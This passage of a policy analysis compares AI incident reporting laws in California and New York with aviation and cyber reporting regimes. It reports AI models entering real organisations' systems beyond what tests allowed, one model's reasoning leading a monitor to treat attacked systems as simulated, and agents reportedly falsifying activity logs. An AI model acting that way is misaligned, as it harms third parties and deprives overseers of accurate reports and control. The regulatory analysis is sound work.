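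None of this protects a company that reports itself, and it gives limited help to an engineer who reports their own mistake, such as switching off a safety filter. If the report qualifies for protection, the company may not dismiss the engineer for making it. But it may still dismiss them for switching off the filter if it can prove that it would have done so without the report. In US aviation, a pilot in the equivalent position could claim a waiver from the regulator.

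### Would Anthropic have had to report?

Incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how little the two laws cover. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

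Three of SB 53's four definitions are fairly easy to rule out:

- **Access to model weights.** The incidents involved Claude entering other organisations' systems, and Anthropic described no theft of or tampering with Claude's own weights. It also reported no death or injury.
- **Catastrophic risk.** An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed forms of conduct, but the reported harm came nowhere near 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. The most serious impact that Anthropic identified in July included access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
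- **Loss of control.** Anthropic arguably lost control of models that entered systems it never meant them to reach. Without death or bodily injury, that is not reportable.

The definition covering deception is harder to rule out because it requires no harm. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception against the developer. Anthropic was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion probably would not apply to its incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

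The remaining question is whether Claude used "deceptive techniques", a term neither state defines, to subvert Anthropic's controls or monitoring. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, but that the reasoning of one model, Claude Mythos 5, was biased towards continuing its task. There was weak evidence that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. In a later test, the model's reasoning also led an automated monitor to treat the systems the model was attacking as simulated.

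Misleading a monitor through biased reasoning is probably not the same as using deception to subvert it, so the incidents were probably not reportable. But Anthropic made this assessment of its own models, and the law would also have let the company make the initial decision about whether to report. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told the 10 August hearing that the Hugging Face attack involving OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. According to Mission Local, METR later found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks much closer to deception against a developer. The official spoke before METR published that finding, so his statement does not show how the state would treat falsified logs. Mission Local itself says that SB 53 did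 not cover the Anthropic incidents either.

The result would be the same in New York, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) uses the same four definitions. New York's "reasonable belief" trigger would matter only if Anthropic had found stronger signs of deception. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. With those signs, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 27 July, before publication, and California's 15-day deadline on 8 August, after it.

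A company reporting on a short deadline may also give an explanation that later proves wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Even if the incidents had been reportable, neither state would have required Anthropic to amend its report, though both would have allowed it to.

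OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Anthropic's voluntary account contained much more than California's four items. Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the tests. It also acknowledged that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Other developers can learn from that admission, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered could use it in a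 negligence claim, and neither state's law would prevent that.

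## Can reporting be compulsory without being punitive?

The AI laws in the EU, California and New York compel companies to report and leave the authorities free to use the reports against them. ASRS is voluntary and protects pilots who file. At least two laws outside AI both compel reports and protect them. Such laws are unusual because, as Wei and Heim found, few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability.

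### Why the two aims pull apart

In the nine industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, the two aims tend to lead to different design choices:

| Design choice | For learning | For accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually compulsory |
| Events covered | Near misses as well as harm | Mostly death, serious injury and other severe harm |
| Recipient | Often a body that cannot punish | A regulator |
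| Identity of a company that reports | Hidden, or known but protected | Known at least to the recipient |
| What follows | Analysis and shared lessons | Orders to correct the failure, or penalties |

They suggest that a government wanting both may need several systems, each with one aim. For instance, it could run a voluntary exchange for learning and separately let the public send complaints that trigger audits.

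Rarity doesn't show that a combined system is impossible. The case studies come from the United States, so they leave out the European aviation law described below, which is probably the best counterexample.

### What compulsion achieves

Most of the evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour comes from the data breach laws that Wei and Heim cite, which cut identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

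Mandatory reporting also produces many reports. By one estimate, medical device manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) central database, because the law requires them to. The estimate doesn't show which reports taught the FDA the most. If the breach laws worked by deterring careless firms, they worked through accountability. Neither result shows that companies explain their failures candidly when they are required to report them.

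Carmakers' conduct gives a reason for doubt. When the US road safety regulator did not make clear which defect documents they had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or sent confusing answers. One later recalled vehicles for problems it had said were unrelated to safety.

### What a duty limited to severe harm misses

Compulsory systems generally cover only the worst events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A duty to report only major harm would have excluded more than 99% of those incidents. AI incidents may not follow the same proportions, but SB 53 and Article 73 of the EU AI Act have similar thresholds.

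The main argument for a protected voluntary channel is that it can collect events that no law requires anyone to report. This is not an argument against compulsion, because a legislature can extend the duty to near misses, but someone then has to define a near miss. A vague definition lets companies avoid reporting, and a very broad one can overwhelm the recipient with trivial reports.

### Would AI companies use a voluntary channel?

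Wei and Heim see other obstacles besides competition and secrecy among AI developers. The FAA runs another of its voluntary programmes, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in partnership with unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. An AI engineer therefore has no comparable body to negotiate protection from an employer or to vouch for the reporting system.

A reader's comment under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an August 2026 opinion piece by a pilot, suggests that a waiver like the FAA's may give AI developers less incentive to report than it gives pilots. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, so a pilot gains something from the waiver because the FAA may well discover the violation anyway. An AI regulator usually cannot see inside a company, and a developer that expects nobody to find out gains much less from the same promise.

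The article is about SAFE, a voluntary exchange that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed mainly for AI security incidents. The proposal suggests that some organisations want to share failures. But governments and standards bodies would only be observers, and CircleID criticises the proposal for having no public, non-commercial body comparable to NASA to receive reports.

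### What the AI proposals offer

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, avoids much of this problem by starting with the government itself. In its 2024 policy paper, Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, recommended three steps to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

- create a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services, perhaps by expanding its existing standard for disclosing algorithms
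- ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps in reporting are
- build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database

A government department has no competitors to hide incidents from, and ministers can order it to report. This first step, reporting by government, would reveal an AI system that wrongly stopped people's benefits, for example, but not a failure inside a private laboratory. The paper's executive summary calls for investigations to find root causes and suggests that publishing the government's own reports could support accountability. It doesn't mention blame, immunity or protection for people who report. Its closest recommendation is to find out which incentives a working system would need.

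*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes a larger system for the United States with three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, companies and individuals could volunteer reports of others, and members of the public could report harm they had suffered or noticed. All reports would go to an independent outside body, and a separate agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

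They reject a purely voluntary system because in healthcare it produced few reports, and researchers could not compare the data. Their design would therefore still work if AI companies ignored the voluntary channel. Reports from the public might fill some of the gap, as when independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems. But Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own test records, which the public could not have done. The system would still depend on what companies had to report and how honestly they reported it.

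CSET's later brief sets out what they should have to report. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, put near misses under the mandatory duty, such as a driverless car that runs a stop sign when no other car is near. They leave hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event, to voluntary reporting. A mandatory report would cover:

- whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, and of what type
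- the technical and human factors that contributed
- the severity, including how many people were exposed and whether the harm can be repaired
- documentation of the AI system, its model and its data
- the circumstances, including the safeguards and policies already in place
- who was involved or affected
- the response, and an assessment of the ethical impact

Other developers would learn far more from CSET's version than from California's four items, but a company would also have to record its own mistakes, since the contributing factors include weak governance. If the authority could use that record to impose a fine, the company's lawyers would probably make the answer as uninformative as the form allowed.

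*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a regime that is compulsory at every stage. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, so competitors would learn from the incident without anyone volunteering the lessons. But a developer could have fewer incidents to report by making vaguer claims, unless the agency also reviewed the argument before release.

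In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose starting with a narrow duty to report severe events and a voluntary channel for other events. A company that reported promptly and openly could receive a "safe harbour" from punitive enforcement, unless it had committed wilful negligence or misconduct.

US practice offers little precedent for giving that protection to companies that have to report. In the 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare, the clearest liability protections go to people who report voluntarily. For example, healthcare providers who volunteer reports to the FDA's drug safety system are shielded from civil liability, but the comparison lists no such shield for manufacturers, which must report. California's compulsory data breach reports carry no protection.

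### Europe's aviation law

Reporting in European aviation is both compulsory and non-punitive. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, obliges pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report listed events that may pose a significant risk to safety. The list includes near misses, such as near collisions. An employee normally has 72 hours to tell the employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the employee's report.

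In return, the regulation provides versions of all four protections that ASRS offers:

- **Confidentiality and de-identification.** Employers must restrict access to the reporter's personal details, and authorities may not record them in the national database.
- **Use restriction.** Authorities and employers may not use reports to attribute blame or liability. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against the person who filed it or anyone named in it.
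- **Waiver of sanction.** A member state may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that it knows about only because someone reported it. National criminal law still applies.

The regulation also forbids employers to penalise staff or contractors because of what a reporter disclosed, which closes the gap that limited C3RS on the railways.

European aviation calls the underlying principle "just culture". Under the definition quoted in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, front-line staff are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. *Just Culture*, a statement by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists the same three exceptions.

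The regulation's own exceptions are more exact. A reporter loses protection in two cases. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. Ordinary carelessness therefore does not remove protection.

Suppose a similar rule covered an AI engineer who had disabled a monitoring tool. It would protect the engineer if they had confused two settings, but might not if they had knowingly left a dangerous model unmonitored to meet a deadline. Many real cases would fall in between, and the engineer would have to report before learning how the authority or employer viewed the case. The regulation reduces this uncertainty by requiring employers to write down how they apply just culture, after consulting staff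 representatives. Each member state must also name a body that employees can complain to.

Denmark had introduced a similar exchange in 2001, after the head of its air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why members were reluctant to report. The law made reporting compulsory and confidential. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was protected from punishment, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

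According to widely quoted figures, Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before a new reporting system began and 980 in its first year. This increase makes it hard to argue that a legal duty to report must suppress candour. But the law introduced the duty, the new system and immunity together, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed. The figures also don't measure how many accidents were prevented.

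Voluntary reporting is still useful even where reporting is compulsory and reporters are protected. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) describes an independent British scheme that runs alongside the regulator's occurrence reporting. The scheme lets people raise safety concerns without revealing their identity to colleagues, managers or the regulator.

### The US cyber incident law

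Regulation 376/2014 defines a reporter as a natural person, so it is an imperfect model for laws that oblige companies to report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in 2022, is a closer model. The government had previously relied on voluntary cooperation, and SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to concerns that followed the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks.

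Under CIRCIA, companies that run critical infrastructure must report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have 72 hours from reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, and 24 hours from paying a ransom. The Act limits what others can do with the report in three main ways:

- Federal, state and local authorities may not regulate or punish a company using information that they obtained solely through its report to CISA. This does not bind an agency that expressly accepts those reports as meeting its own reporting rules.
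- Neither the report nor any document created solely to prepare it can serve as evidence in court or before a regulator, and opponents cannot obtain either through discovery.
- Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report that the Act requires.

A company that does not report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information and, if it does not answer adequately within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. If CISA finds possible grounds for a penalty or prosecution in the company's response to the subpoena, it can pass that response to the relevant regulator or the Attorney General, who may use it. The Act therefore makes reporting safer than staying silent, which none of the AI laws clearly does.

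CIRCIA has no exception for gross negligence and hardly needs one, because it does not excuse the conduct behind an incident. A regulator can still punish a negligent company using evidence from sources other than the report. Regulation 376/2014 needs its exceptions because it can stop authorities from acting on a violation at all.

The word "solely" also limits the protection, because a regulator may receive the same facts under its own rule. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal cyber incident reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) wants policymakers to harmonise such rules by tying them to their public policy purposes.

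In private lawsuits, the protection covers the report but not the investigation behind it. A company in Capital One's position would still have to hand over its forensic report. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may keep fewer records when they fear opponents will use them in court. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from discovery. But the survey measured individuals' intentions, and companies might behave differently.

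CIRCIA's effect on candour is still unknown because its reporting duty has not started. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

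### Which protections could carry over to AI

CIRCIA's use restriction would be the easiest to copy. If SB 53 had one, a developer could tell California that its staff had skipped a promised safety test without giving the attorney general the evidence for a lawsuit. The attorney general could still sue on evidence from a whistleblower, a victim or the company's own published account. But a use restriction would weaken accountability more in AI than in aviation, because AI regulators have fewer independent ways to discover a violation. Legislators could limit this effect by also copying CIRCIA's subpoena rule, so that the restriction benefited only companies that reported on time.

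The European ban on retaliation by employers could also carry over to AI, where it would help engineers who report their own mistakes, since SB 53 leaves them exposed. The ban does not depend on unions or on companies agreeing to join. The regulation's requirement to consult staff representatives would be harder to apply at companies that have none.

De-identification would help individual engineers more than their employers, whose models other developers might still recognise.

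A waiver of sanctions for companies is the hardest to justify. Aviation's waivers cover inadvertent violations, and a pilot's slip is usually inadvertent. A company that releases a model without a promised test has usually chosen to do so, even if it did not intend the resulting harm. The safe harbour that Gailmard and colleagues propose would have to distinguish a reasonable decision that went wrong from wilful negligence, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The reader who commented on CircleID's article also doubted that lawmakers or voters would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes from test environments.

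California and New York could restrict how their own officials use reports, but they could not fully protect those reports in court. Federal judges generally apply federal privilege rules to claims under federal law, such as those under the federal computer hacking statute. Congress would have to protect the reports from discovery in those cases, as it did for reports filed under CIRCIA.
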